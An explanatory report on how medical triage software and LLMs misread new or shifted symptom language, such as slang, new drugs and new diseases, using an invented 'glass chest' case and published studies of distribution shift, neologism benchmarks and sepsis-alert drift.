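# When medical triage AI meets new symptom language: how it misreads patients and how to detect the change before harm

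## What triage systems read and how patients' words change

Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it on arrival, because patients often come in faster than staff can see them. Telephone lines, clinics and online message services do it too. Traditionally, a nurse listens to the patient, looks at them, measures a few vital signs and decides. Software now does part of this work by reading what patients write, or what nurses write about them, and estimating each case's urgency.

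Most of these systems learned from past records, so they work best when patients describe illness in the words those records contain. But patients' words change as they pick up slang, take new drugs, and catch new diseases, or when a hospital begins serving people who speak differently from its earlier patients. Any of these changes can lead a system to rate an emergency as minor.

### Urgency on a five-level scale

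Most emergency departments grade urgency on five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. American departments usually use the Emergency Severity Index, which the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) presents as four questions in a fixed order. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. If so, the patient is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will use, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

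That last step does not depend on words. A patient who describes breathing trouble in a way nobody understands still shows a low reading on the oxygen monitor. Someone typing a message from home usually has no monitor, so triage has to rely on their words alone.

The association says 94% of US emergency departments use the index, while *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) puts the figure at over 70%. Other countries have their own five-level scales, with levels that mean different things. According to *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the Australasian Triage Scale is based on the longest acceptable wait for a doctor, whereas the American index is based on expected resources. A model trained on one hospital's triage levels therefore learns the scale that hospital uses.

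### Two kinds of error

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. To count either, someone has to decide afterwards how urgent the patient really was, and the counts depend heavily on how they decide.

Sax and colleagues judged triage decisions by what happened later in the visit. They studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. They counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if, for example, staff later gave a lifesaving intervention or one of a set of critical drugs. By their definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. In about 12,000 of the under-triaged visits, the critical drug was concentrated dextrose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar.

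The 3.3% figure can make triage look safer than it is for critically ill patients, because it is a share of all visits, and most visits are not critical. Triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients. This is its sensitivity, the share of truly urgent patients whom a nurse or system rates as urgent. Sensitivity is more useful than the 3.3% figure for judging whether triage misses emergencies.

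Other counts differ a good deal. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites one group of studies with about 23% under-triage and a South Korean comparison with 5%. It also gives the American College of Surgeons' suggested limits of 5% for under-triage and 25–35% for over-triage in trauma patients. The limit for over-triage is set higher because over-triage wastes a bed and some staff time, while under-triage can leave a dying person in the waiting room. Still, human triage is far from perfect, and a claim that software beats nurses means little without a definition of error.

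### Whose words reach the software

The chief complaint is the short statement of why the patient came. *Calibrating a chief complaint list for low resource settings* describes it as the reason for seeking care, often in the patient's own words, whereas *Structured classification for ED presenting complaints* treats it as a professional's interpretation. The complaint may also pass through more than one staff member. At the university hospital in Albuquerque described in *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints*, a nurse recorded the complaint and a clerk typed it in, usually as free text, which the clerk found more convenient than choosing from a menu. The triage note is a fuller record that contains the complaint, the relevant history, the vital signs and the triage level the nurse assigned.

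A patient's complaint can change a lot before it appears on the screen. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) cites a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient's and physician's descriptions of the complaint disagreed in 32.6% of cases. Patients named a median of two symptoms and physicians one. Patients and physicians can also mean different things by the same word. "Dizzy" may mean that the room is spinning, that the patient is unsteady, or that he is about to faint.

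A nurse can ask the patient which it is. She can also replace a new expression with a standard one in her note, which helps any software that reads the note if she understood the patient. If she misunderstood, the software receives a familiar but wrong complaint, without the odd phrase that might have prompted someone to check.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest triage systems use keyword rules. Someone, ideally a clinician, lists words and phrases such as "chest pain", "can't breathe" and "overdose". The software flags any patient message, call handler's note or nurse's complaint field that contains one of them, and a nurse or call handler sees the flag and decides what to do. The software doesn't learn, so it catches an expression only after a person has added it to the list.

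A classifier that uses only coded fields never receives the patient's own words. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained one on 40,309 attendances at Southampton General Hospital in England. Its inputs were age, mode of arrival, vital signs, past diagnoses and the category of complaint. It estimated the probability that the hospital would admit the patient, an imperfect proxy for urgency. It was intended for triage staff, as a check on their own judgement, and for bed planners.

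A person or a program still has to turn the patient's words into a code. For the triage model in *Comparison of adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system and artificial neutral networks model*, researchers converted each free-text complaint into a number from a standard list called CEDIS. Software can do this too. One of the 20 studies reviewed in *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used 1.8 million free-text complaints to predict the label that a clinician would choose. In systems of this kind, a new expression causes harm early, when the person or program assigns it the wrong code.

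Fine-tuned language models take word order into account. Earlier text classifiers mostly counted words and ignored their order, which made negation hard, because "no chest pain" contains "chest pain". To build a fine-tuned model, a developer takes a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, such as Google's BERT, and trains it further on local notes with known outcomes. Stewart and colleagues describe an Australian example that predicted admission from the free-text history alone, using records of 249,532 visits. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random admitted patient above a random discharged one, was 0.88. It was right more often than five emergency consultants (83% against 78%), but it caught a smaller share of the patients who needed admission (72% against 90%), which is the comparison that matters for under-triage.

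In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on patients' messages to their doctors rather than on nurses' notes. Some of the messages came from a patient portal, the website through which a clinic and its patients correspond. The model picks the more urgent message in every pair, and messages with more wins go higher in the doctor's inbox. The doctor eventually gets to every message, perhaps within two or three working days, so a patient whose message is ranked too low waits longer.

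Real portal messages are scarce because they are private, so some developers train on artificial ones. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a small classifier that rated urgency correctly in 81% of test messages, but another language model wrote all of those messages. They will not include slang that patients coin later. Gatto and colleagues needed only 60 artificial messages and wrote them by hand because machine-written ones did not sound enough like patients.

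The fourth kind is the chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict how it continues. A chatbot reads the patient's own words over several turns and can ask what they mean. When patients consult a general-purpose chatbot at home, no nurse checks its advice before they act on it. Sorin and Klang cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public in which help from an LLM did not improve participants' choices about what to do in fictional medical scenarios. Some participants left out relevant facts, and the models sometimes misinterpreted their questions.

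Hospitals have also tried using chatbots to take patients' histories before visits. In a Chinese trial that Sorin and Klang describe, a chatbot called PreA interviewed each patient for about three and a half minutes and sent a report to the specialist, who could correct it. *Use of artificial intelligence for reverse referral* describes an app that used older language processing rather than an LLM. It advised low-urgency patients in a hospital emergency department either to keep waiting or to walk ten minutes to an urgent care centre, but the patients decided which to do.

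It is hard to tell from the research literature how many of these systems hospitals use. Stewart and colleagues, who searched up to January 2022, found one deployment among 20 studies. Srirag and colleagues found no deployments within an emergency department among 46 papers, only five of which dealt with triage. But these counts cover only published work, and vendors do not have to publish. Patients can also ask a chatbot about chest pain on their phones without any hospital having deployed a system.

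### Distribution shift

The same notation applies to all four kinds. Let x be what the system receives (words, codes, vital signs) and y the patient's urgency. Then P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) is the share of patients at each level of urgency, and P(y|x) is the probability of each level given the input. A learned system estimates P(y|x) from past cases and, in Srirag and colleagues' formulation, outputs the level with the highest estimated probability. A keyword list is a rough, handmade version of the same estimate. Neither estimate changes until someone retrains the model or edits the list.

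Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives. Many writers call it dataset shift or drift. It can affect each of the three quantities.

A change in P(x) means that some inputs become more or less common. Duckworth and colleagues give falling smoking rates as a slow example. A fast change happened at their own hospital in spring 2020, when fewer people walked in and fewer came with wounds. A system can do worse after such a change if it handles the newly common inputs badly, even if each input still means what it used to.

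A change in P(y) means the share of urgent patients rises or falls. At Southampton, the proportion of attendances that ended in admission jumped at the start of the pandemic. If admission is a proxy for urgency, a larger share of these patients were urgent than in the training data.

A change in P(y|x), usually called concept shift or concept drift, means that the same input now goes with a different urgency. A cough and a fever in a healthy forty-year-old carried a different risk in March 2020 than in November 2019. Duckworth and colleagues mention a less obvious cause. When a hospital changes its procedures, patients who present just as before may have different outcomes. These patients may be as ill as before, but the label, which is the recorded outcome against which developers check the system, has changed.

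The three quantities cannot move independently, because

$$P(y) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

If the share of urgent patients changes, either the mix of inputs or their link to urgency has changed. These are hard to tell apart in real records. Duckworth and colleagues saw their model get slightly worse during the first wave of COVID-19 and could not say which change was responsible.

Population shift is a change in who the patients are or which illnesses they have. It changes P(x) and usually P(y). P(y|x) can stay the same if the new patients use familiar words in the familiar sense and their illnesses are no more dangerous than the ones those words described before.

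Vocabulary shift is a change in the words patients use or in what those words mean. A new word changes P(x), and because it never occurred in the training data, the system could not learn P(y|x) for it. An old word with a new meaning changes P(y|x) but may hardly change P(x), because patients were already using the word.

In this second case, the link between the text the software receives and the urgency has changed, even though low oxygen is as dangerous under one name as under another. If x stood for the symptom instead of the text, the link between x and urgency would be unchanged.

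### Where unfamiliar language comes from

There are at least five sources, and each has real precedents.

- **A new disease.** In 2020 people with COVID-19 began to report a sudden loss of smell, which few triage records had ever connected with a dangerous infection.
- **A new drug or exposure.** In 2019 American hospitals admitted more than 2,000 people with lung injuries from vaping, many of whom complained of nausea and vomiting as well as breathlessness.
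- **A new word for an old symptom.** "Scromiting", a blend of "screaming" and "vomiting", came into use in the late 2010s for the violent vomiting that heavy cannabis use can cause.
- **An old word with a new meaning.** "Tranq" was short for any tranquilliser until drug users in the eastern United States took it over for xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into fentanyl.
- **New speakers.** Some Spanish-speaking patients from the Caribbean report an *ataque de nervios*, literally an attack of nerves, a recognised cultural idiom of distress that can include trembling, shouting and a feeling of heat rising in the chest.

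The last source is the broadest because it includes any language that is new to the system. A teenager's slang, a regional dialect and a second-language speaker's literal translation may all be decades old and still be missing from the records of a hospital that served few such patients. Translation can also introduce errors before any software is involved. Sorin and Klang cite research on children's emergency visits in which a smaller proportion of errors were potentially harmful with professional interpreters than with informal interpreters or no interpreter.

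In practice, these sources of change overlap. A new drug brings new symptoms, and its users have their own words for them and may be younger than the clinic's other patients. One outbreak can therefore cause both a population shift and a vocabulary shift.

### "Glass chest": an invented case

The case that follows is invented, and so are all its numbers.

A triage service receives 7,000 written complaints a week, of which 700 are urgent. The system catches 630 of the urgent ones, a sensitivity of 90%, and misses 70, or 1% of all complaints. About once a week, a patient writes "glass chest" to mean an injury from broken glass.

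Then a new inhaled product comes out, and its users begin to call chest tightness with falling oxygen "glass chest". The phrase appears 6 times in the first week of the outbreak. In the second week, 30 extra patients use it, 20 of whom are urgent. The system catches 8 of the urgent patients, a sensitivity of 40% in this group, and rates the other 12 too low.

With the extra patients, the service receives 7,030 complaints in the second week, 720 of them urgent, so the urgent share, P(y), rises only from 10.0% to 10.2%. P(x) also barely changes, because the 30 new complaints make up about 0.4% of the week's text and both words in the phrase are ordinary. But P(y|x) has changed for this one phrase, because patients now use it to describe a different illness.

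## How an unfamiliar phrase produces the wrong urgency

Suppose a patient in the invented case types "glass chest since last night, can hardly do the stairs". A nurse on the phone would probably ask what a glass chest is. Most triage software doesn't ask, and has to produce a rating from whatever it can match in the message. Each kind of system goes wrong at a different point in this process.

### Rules and fixed fields

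Suppose a keyword system's urgent list contains "chest pain" and "can't breathe", while a second list sends messages containing "glass", "cut" or "stitches" to the minor-wound queue. The message contains "chest" but not "chest pain", and the urgent list has no terms for trouble with stairs. "Glass" is on the second list, so the software treats the message as a minor wound. It will do the same for everyone who uses the phrase, unless they also write something from the urgent list.

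If nothing had matched, the result would depend on whether the designer had chosen to send unmatched messages to a nurse or to the routine queue. The routine queue is cheaper, but choosing it assumes that a missing match means nothing is wrong.

Systems built on fixed fields can also treat an unrecorded symptom as absent. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two patient-facing triage tools on 10,030 emergency records. One prompted an LLM to choose a level on the Emergency Severity Index. The other used a statistical model based on age, sex, two past illnesses, nine indicators for the chief complaint and a set of yes-or-no symptom indicators. If the notes did not mention a symptom, the statistical model received a "no" for it. If a patient described chest tightness in a phrase that none of the fields picked up, the model would presumably also receive a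 "no" and rate the patient as having no chest tightness.

The statistical model under-triaged 29.8% of cases and the prompted LLM 13.1%. Among patients whom nurses had put at level 1, the statistical model rated 45.1% at level 3 or less urgent, whereas nearly all the LLM's misses were by one level. The comparison doesn't show that the fixed fields caused the difference, because the tools differed in other ways too. The researchers also did not test new wording. But they had fitted the statistical model to the same records, which should have improved its results.

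The statistical tool and the LLM each rated 40 written cases 20 times. The statistical tool gave each case the same urgency level every time, while the LLM gave its most common level for the case in 85% of runs. The statistical tool's consistency makes it easier to audit, but re-running a misread message through it will never expose the mistake.

### The nearest category

Other systems compare meanings instead of looking for exact words. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. To code a complaint x, the system computes its embedding e(x), compares it with the embedding e(c) of every category c on its list, and picks the most similar one:

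$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(e(x),\, e(c)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Some category always has the highest cosine, so the system always returns a category, even for text unrelated to symptoms, such as a song lyric.

A designer can set a minimum similarity score and send anything below it to a person. This helps with gibberish and with words unlike anything on the list, but it may not help with "glass chest". Suppose, still in the invented case, that the minimum is 0.50 and the phrase scores 0.71 against "cut from broken glass", 0.64 against "chest pain" and 0.38 against "difficulty breathing". The system chooses the wound category, with a score well above the minimum, because the phrase resembles what people with cuts from broken glass have written. The narrow gap between the top two scores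 is a better warning than the top score, and a system that referred messages with such close scores to a nurse would catch this one.

Coding can lose information even when the match is reasonable. Heerschap and colleagues tried mapping free-text complaints to ICPC-2, a coding scheme for primary care, but left the codes out of their main analysis because they hid some of the variety in emergency symptoms.

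### Pieces of words and the commonest answer

A trained classifier learns for itself how to match text to an answer, but it too has to choose from a fixed list. In *Evaluating robustness of language models for chief complaint extraction from patient-generated text* (2019), Valmianski, Goodwin and colleagues trained several classifiers on roughly 200,000 notes that Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California had typed when booking appointments. Each classifier chose among 795 complaint categories. One counted words and word pairs, and the others used versions of BERT. The one that counted words did slightly better than the BERT classifiers on notes the researchers had held back for testing.

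The researchers then made up some awkward messages. For "feel like i can't brethe", the word-counting classifier's top category was cough. It also chose cough for "i feel wobbly" and "feel like can't get enough oxygen", apparently because cough was a common category and the rest of the message contained little useful information. For "discomfort whenever I move", it relied on one strong word and chose abdominal discomfort. The BERT-based model gave sensible answers for all four. The paper lists only 19 such examples, so they show how a classifier can fail but not how often. The word-counting classifier had the better average score, which gave no indication that it would classify breathlessness as cough.

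BERT can handle odd spellings partly because it can process words that weren't in its training text. Its tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words such as "glass" and "chest" whole and breaks rarer words into pieces that are in the vocabulary, so "scromiting" might become "sc", "rom" and "iting". Each piece carries associations from other words that contained it in the training text. These may help, or they may have nothing to do with vomiting.

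When the text gives a model little evidence, the commonest outcome has the advantage. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{urgent} \mid x)}{P(\text{not urgent} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{urgent})}{P(x \mid \text{not urgent})} \times \frac{P(\text{urgent})}{P(\text{not urgent})}$$

In the invented service, 10% of complaints are urgent, so the starting odds of urgency are 1 to 9. Two thirds of the extra "glass chest" patients are urgent, so their odds should be 2 to 1, which means the phrase would have to multiply the starting odds by 18. A phrase that the model has never linked to urgency multiplies them by about 1 and leaves the patient at the average risk. A phrase that has appeared only in messages about small cuts multiplies them by less than 1.

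A fine-tuned model does not literally do this sum, and the BERT-based model in Valmianski's examples did not default to cough. But if 90% of the training records are not urgent, training rewards a model for answering "not urgent" whenever the words give no information about urgency.

### New words and new meanings

Social media users write "unalive" to mean "kill" or to refer to suicide, largely because they expect platforms to hide posts that contain the usual words. A patient may use the same word in a message to a clinic, such as "I want to unalive myself". A keyword list containing "suicide" and "kill myself" misses this message. A classifier built on the original BERT, from 2018, was pretrained on text that mostly predates the word's spread and may have to interpret it from pieces such as "un" and "alive". A recent LLM was probably trained on many examples of the word.

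A patient could die if triage AI misses the word "unalive," but the word is easy to spot because it does not appear in a clinic's older complaints. Anyone who compares this month's words with last year's will find it.

"Glass chest" gives no such sign, because both words are in the training records, the tokeniser keeps both whole, and the pair may also appear there in messages about broken glass. The model can therefore rate the patient as non-urgent with high confidence, meaning that it assigns a high probability to that rating. A safeguard that refers low-confidence cases to a nurse would then not refer this patient. The same confidence was justified a month earlier, when everyone who wrote "glass chest" had a cut.

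There is some evidence for this difference in general language. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) built a benchmark called NEO-BENCH from 2,505 neologisms, meaning new English words and new senses of old ones, that spread around 2020–2023. Models split wholly new words into the most fragments and gave them the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. They tended to read old words with new senses literally. For example, one model defined "angel shot", a code that tells a bartender that a customer feels unsafe, as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. This is close to the triage problem, since the customer is asking for help in words that sound like a drinks order.

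### What the new-word benchmarks found

The rest of NEO-BENCH's results are mostly out of date, because the strongest model it tested was GPT-4. The researchers had systems translate 100 English sentences, each containing a neologism, into Chinese. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the commercial translation services got 34–47% of them right. When the researchers replaced the neologism with an ordinary word that suited the sentence, the figure rose to 67–73%. Even for the 64 words where GPT-4 passed every other test of understanding, it translated only 53% of the sentences well.

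Two Korean benchmarks from September and October 2026 cover more recent models. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 neologisms that Korean newspapers had used since 2020. In one task, the models picked the new word that belonged in a gap in a real sentence. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 66% right, and the average was 47%. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4. Most of the wrong choices were plausible words with a related meaning or form.

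The models did better when they saw an example of the word in use. When they wrote definitions, which another LLM scored out of ten, the average score rose from 5.9 with the word alone to 7.2 with an example. They also put 51% of the words into the right one of 16 subject categories with an example, compared with 37% without.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested 21 models and separated words that appeared before each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, from later ones. The averages were as follows:

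| Models | Words first seen | Defined from the word alone | Defined with one sentence of use | Picked for a gap in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary | before cutoff | 34.7% | 51.7% | 91.1% |
| 13 proprietary | after cutoff | 11.1% | 31.2% | 83.3% |
| 8 open-weight | before cutoff | 11.1% | 31.4% | 76.5% |
| 8 open-weight | after cutoff | 1.1% | 15.3% | 59.8% |

With one sentence of context, the proprietary models can define nearly three times as many of the later words, but they still can't define two thirds of them. The gap-filling scores are much higher, partly because the researchers replaced any wrong option that also fitted the sentence. Lee and colleagues' scores are lower, probably largely because they deliberately used plausible wrong options.

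A hospital can't assume that a model knows the vocabulary of an outbreak just because its training cutoff came after the outbreak began. Kim and colleagues followed five models year by year and found that each could define only 13–30% of the words that had appeared in its cutoff year. New words are rare at first, and a model needs to encounter them more than a few times to learn them.

### From new words to symptoms

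The benchmarks show that models misunderstand many new words and that context helps. But we can't use them to estimate how many emergencies a model would miss, because defining a word and rating a patient's urgency are different tasks. A model that doesn't know what "glass chest" means could still react to "can hardly do the stairs", while another might define the phrase perfectly and still rate the patient's urgency too low.

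Kim and colleagues allowed a model to answer that it didn't know a word, but counted that answer as wrong, just like a confident false definition. The difference matters even more in triage, where an admission of ignorance can lead to a question for the patient, while a false definition can mean a long wait. A hospital therefore can't tell from the 11.1% in the table how often a model would confidently give a false definition.

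Both Korean benchmarks also leave out old words with new meanings, because it is hard to establish when a new sense began. This is the "glass chest" problem, and the newest models have no score on it. NEO-BENCH did include new senses, but by its own counts they made up only 217 of its 2,505 entries. One result in KoAGE hints that a model's old knowledge of a word can persist even when it is given new information. KoAGE tested models on how words had been formed, first without their definitions and then with them. The definitions raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points on words from after the cutoff but by only 3.3 points on words from before it. This is weak evidence about meaning, though, because the task was about how words are formed.

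Patients also write differently from journalists, who give strangers enough context to follow a sentence. The Kaiser Permanente booking form allowed 50 characters, and the median entry was seven words long. The benchmarks also omit tone, style and relatives who play symptoms down, all of which can affect a rating even when every word is familiar.

### The case for LLMs

Even so, an LLM has a better chance of interpreting "glass chest" correctly than the other three kinds of system. It was trained on an enormous amount of informal text, including forums where people describe their illnesses. It can also consider the patient's mention of stairs alongside the word "glass". In KoAGE, models picked the right word for a gap 85.9% of the time even when they could not define that word, so they can often infer the rough meaning of an unfamiliar expression. A chatbot can also ask the patient what the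 phrase means, as the nurse would.

The model can also look the phrase up if the developer has connected it to a search engine. According to Kim and colleagues, web search reduces the performance gap on new words but doesn't eliminate it. Lee and colleagues suggest having models retrieve examples of a word in use.

Search would work best some weeks into an outbreak, once people have written about the new phrase. In the first week of the invented outbreak, a search would mostly find the old meaning. The model also might not search for "glass chest" at all, because the phrase looks like a description of an accident, whereas "unalive" looks odd enough to prompt a search.

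An LLM may work out the new meaning, ask about it, or confidently apply the old one. If it applies the old one, a longer conversation should correct the mistake, because the patient later mentions breathlessness and someone measures their oxygen level. But the most relevant study suggests that LLMs may not use such later evidence well.

### Evidence that arrives after the complaint

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six LLMs on triage conversations revealed a piece at a time. Real conversations are private, so the researchers used 425 that an LLM wrote from emergency records and 50 that two clinicians wrote. Each model rated the patient on the Emergency Severity Index after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns, which added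 the history and vital signs.

The researchers measured agreement with the correct level by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the share of cases with true level i and predicted level j, and E is the share expected by chance. Because of the squaring, the penalty for rating a level 1 patient as level 5 is 16 times the penalty for rating the same patient as level 2.

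The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record. On the LLM-written conversations, they scored 0.32 to 0.47 after the opening exchange and 0.33 to 0.46 at the end, so the extra history and vital signs did not improve their scores. Having the models reason before answering did not solve the problem. At every stage, every model rated some level 1 patients as less urgent than they were.

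The researchers altered conversations to find out which parts affected the scores. Deleting the chief-complaint exchange lowered the score at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model. Deleting parts of the later conversation changed scores by about 0.05 at most. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the final scores returned to within about 0.03 of the originals.

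Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint, but their results support a weaker claim. By the end of the conversation, deleting the complaint lowered scores by only 0.01 to 0.09, and for three of the six models the uncertainty interval included zero, so the final ratings can't have depended entirely on the complaint. Its position also seems to matter little, since the models did about as well when it came last. The study shows more firmly that the models gained nothing from the later evidence.

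Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the conversations for danger signs outside the complaint exchange, and on average both picked out the same 3.8 signs in each LLM-written level 1 case. Even so, in the four open-weight models, where the researchers could inspect the probabilities, the typical probability of the correct level fell during the conversation to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value. On the clinician-written conversations, it fell in three of the four models.

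Clinicians did far better than the models in a separate test on 50 of the LLM-written conversations, where both could either commit to a level at each checkpoint or wait for more. Most models committed after a quarter or half of the later turns, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943 in the detailed results (the abstract gives 0.929 as the top score), and the best model scored 0.295. However, the clinicians were also co-authors, one had only three months' experience in an emergency department, and nobody in the test was dealing with a real patient. The models also scored higher on the conversations that clinicians had written, between 0.48 and 0.63 by the end, so the LLM-written conversations may exaggerate the models' weakness.

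In the case of the invented patient, the LLM would probably take "glass chest" to mean a cut. When the patient then mentions the stairs and a nurse records a low oxygen level, the model could list both as danger signs and still leave the rating roughly unchanged.

This last step is an inference. The researchers deleted the complaint, moved it and shuffled the turns, but they never replaced the complaint with a misleading one. Later turns can fill the gap left by a missing complaint, and the small effect at the end of the conversation suggests that they often do. A misread complaint is probably harder to correct, because later turns have to overturn the model's existing interpretation.

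A second LLM would be a weak check. On the LLM-written conversations, the six models' ratings agreed with one another at about 0.7 on the same scale, much more closely than any of them matched the correct level. Two models trained on similar text may well both interpret "glass chest" as a cut.

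## Evidence of failure and harm to patients

In the second week of the invented outbreak, the system rates 12 urgent "glass chest" patients too low. None of them has been harmed at that point. They are harmed only if nobody corrects the rating and the wait makes them miss a treatment that would have worked earlier.

Published evidence rarely links a change in patients to more software mistakes and then to injury. Some studies show that a hospital's patients changed, but not that its software then made more mistakes. Others count mistakes on past or invented cases, where the software could not injure anyone.

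### Who could correct the rating

In an emergency department, a triage nurse can usually see that a patient is struggling to breathe, however the software rated the complaint. A message service is riskier because a low rating also delays when anyone sees the message and can correct the rating, so even a nurse who distrusts the software may catch the error late.

Nurses also make mistakes. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, their ratings of children matched the physicians' in only 53.1% of cases.

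It is less clear how often a nurse who does see the patient accepts a wrong rating. The nearest evidence is about doctors, and it suggests that they underuse good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which doctors with an LLM's help diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without it. Both groups did worse than the LLM alone, so the doctors who had its help clearly didn't just copy its answers. But the "glass chest" patients need a nurse who rejects a wrong answer, and people who ignore correct advice aren't necessarily good at that.

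A patient at home has nobody else to correct a wrong rating. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people act on medical advice from LLMs whether or not it is good. One of the paper's reviewers objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, that people in a true emergency are more likely to call the emergency services than to consult a chatbot. That is probably right about a collapse or heavy bleeding, but it is less reassuring about someone whose chest has felt tight since last night and who is asking because they don't know whether it's an emergency.

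If nobody corrects the rating, the harm from the delay depends on the illness. A patient with a sprained wrist may only wait a few hours longer, but a delay can be fatal for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a sepsis alert called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than among patients whose alerts nobody addressed. The review attributes this difference to the prompt response. But staff may have responded fastest to particular kinds of patient, so the delay may explain only part of it.

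### COVID-19 at Southampton

Duckworth and colleagues tested their Southampton admission model, which used no free text, on the first months of COVID-19. Their data covered 82,402 adult attendances between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained the model on the first 40,309 and tested it on 37,367 from before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 4,726 from after it.

The AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. The 95% confidence intervals (0.852–0.859 and 0.814–0.837) don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for such an upheaval. The weekly AUROC showed no clear drop in the first weeks of March, although the patients and the department's procedures had already changed.

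Meanwhile, the model's average precision went up. Precision is the share of patients predicted to need admission whom the hospital did admit, and it depends on how many patients the hospital admits overall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here p is the share of all patients admitted, r is the share of admitted patients whom the model flags (its recall, or sensitivity), and f is the share of discharged patients whom it flags by mistake. In an invented example with r at 75%, f at 20% and p at 30%, precision is 62%. If the model gets worse and f rises to 25%, but a pandemic raises p to 45%, precision climbs to 71%. Something similar happened at Southampton, where the share of patients admitted had jumped.

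To get round this, the researchers compared the two periods at the same recall, 75%, and found that the model raised more false alarms during the pandemic. At that recall, the model misses 25% of admitted patients in both periods, so any loss of accuracy has to appear as false alarms. A hospital using such a model would normally keep its cut-off score the same instead, and then its misses could rise or fall. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the pandemic would have caused more under-triage.

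The influence of individual inputs on the predictions also changed during the pandemic, as measured by SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one moved it. Breathing rate and mode of arrival gained influence. So did the "triage discriminator", a field in which staff record more specific detail about the complaint. The two fields for the complaint itself lost influence, as did the number of other illnesses.

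The complaint fields probably lost influence because the hospital's list had no category for COVID-19 at first. Staff chose vague entries such as "unwell adult" and recorded the useful facts, such as low oxygen or pain on breathing, in the discriminator. The hospital later added a "COVID-19" category, but a model trained before the pandemic would have treated it as missing information. The study therefore shows a coding system that lacked a category for a new illness, but it can't show how a model handles patients' own words. The influence of breathing rate is harder to interpret, because staff were also recording vital signs more often.

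The researchers ran the model on past records, so it did not affect any patient's treatment. The study is good evidence of shift and a modest loss of accuracy, but it provides no evidence about harm to patients.

Slower change can also produce missed cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model for intensive care that researchers trained on patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008–2010.

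### The sepsis alert that Michigan paused

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for this episode and for a possible cause, dataset shift.

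Wong and colleagues then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left them with 35% fewer patients, who were sicker on average. The cancellations explain only part of the rise. If 953 patients a day had still set off alerts, the share would have been about 14%, but the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, to 1,363.

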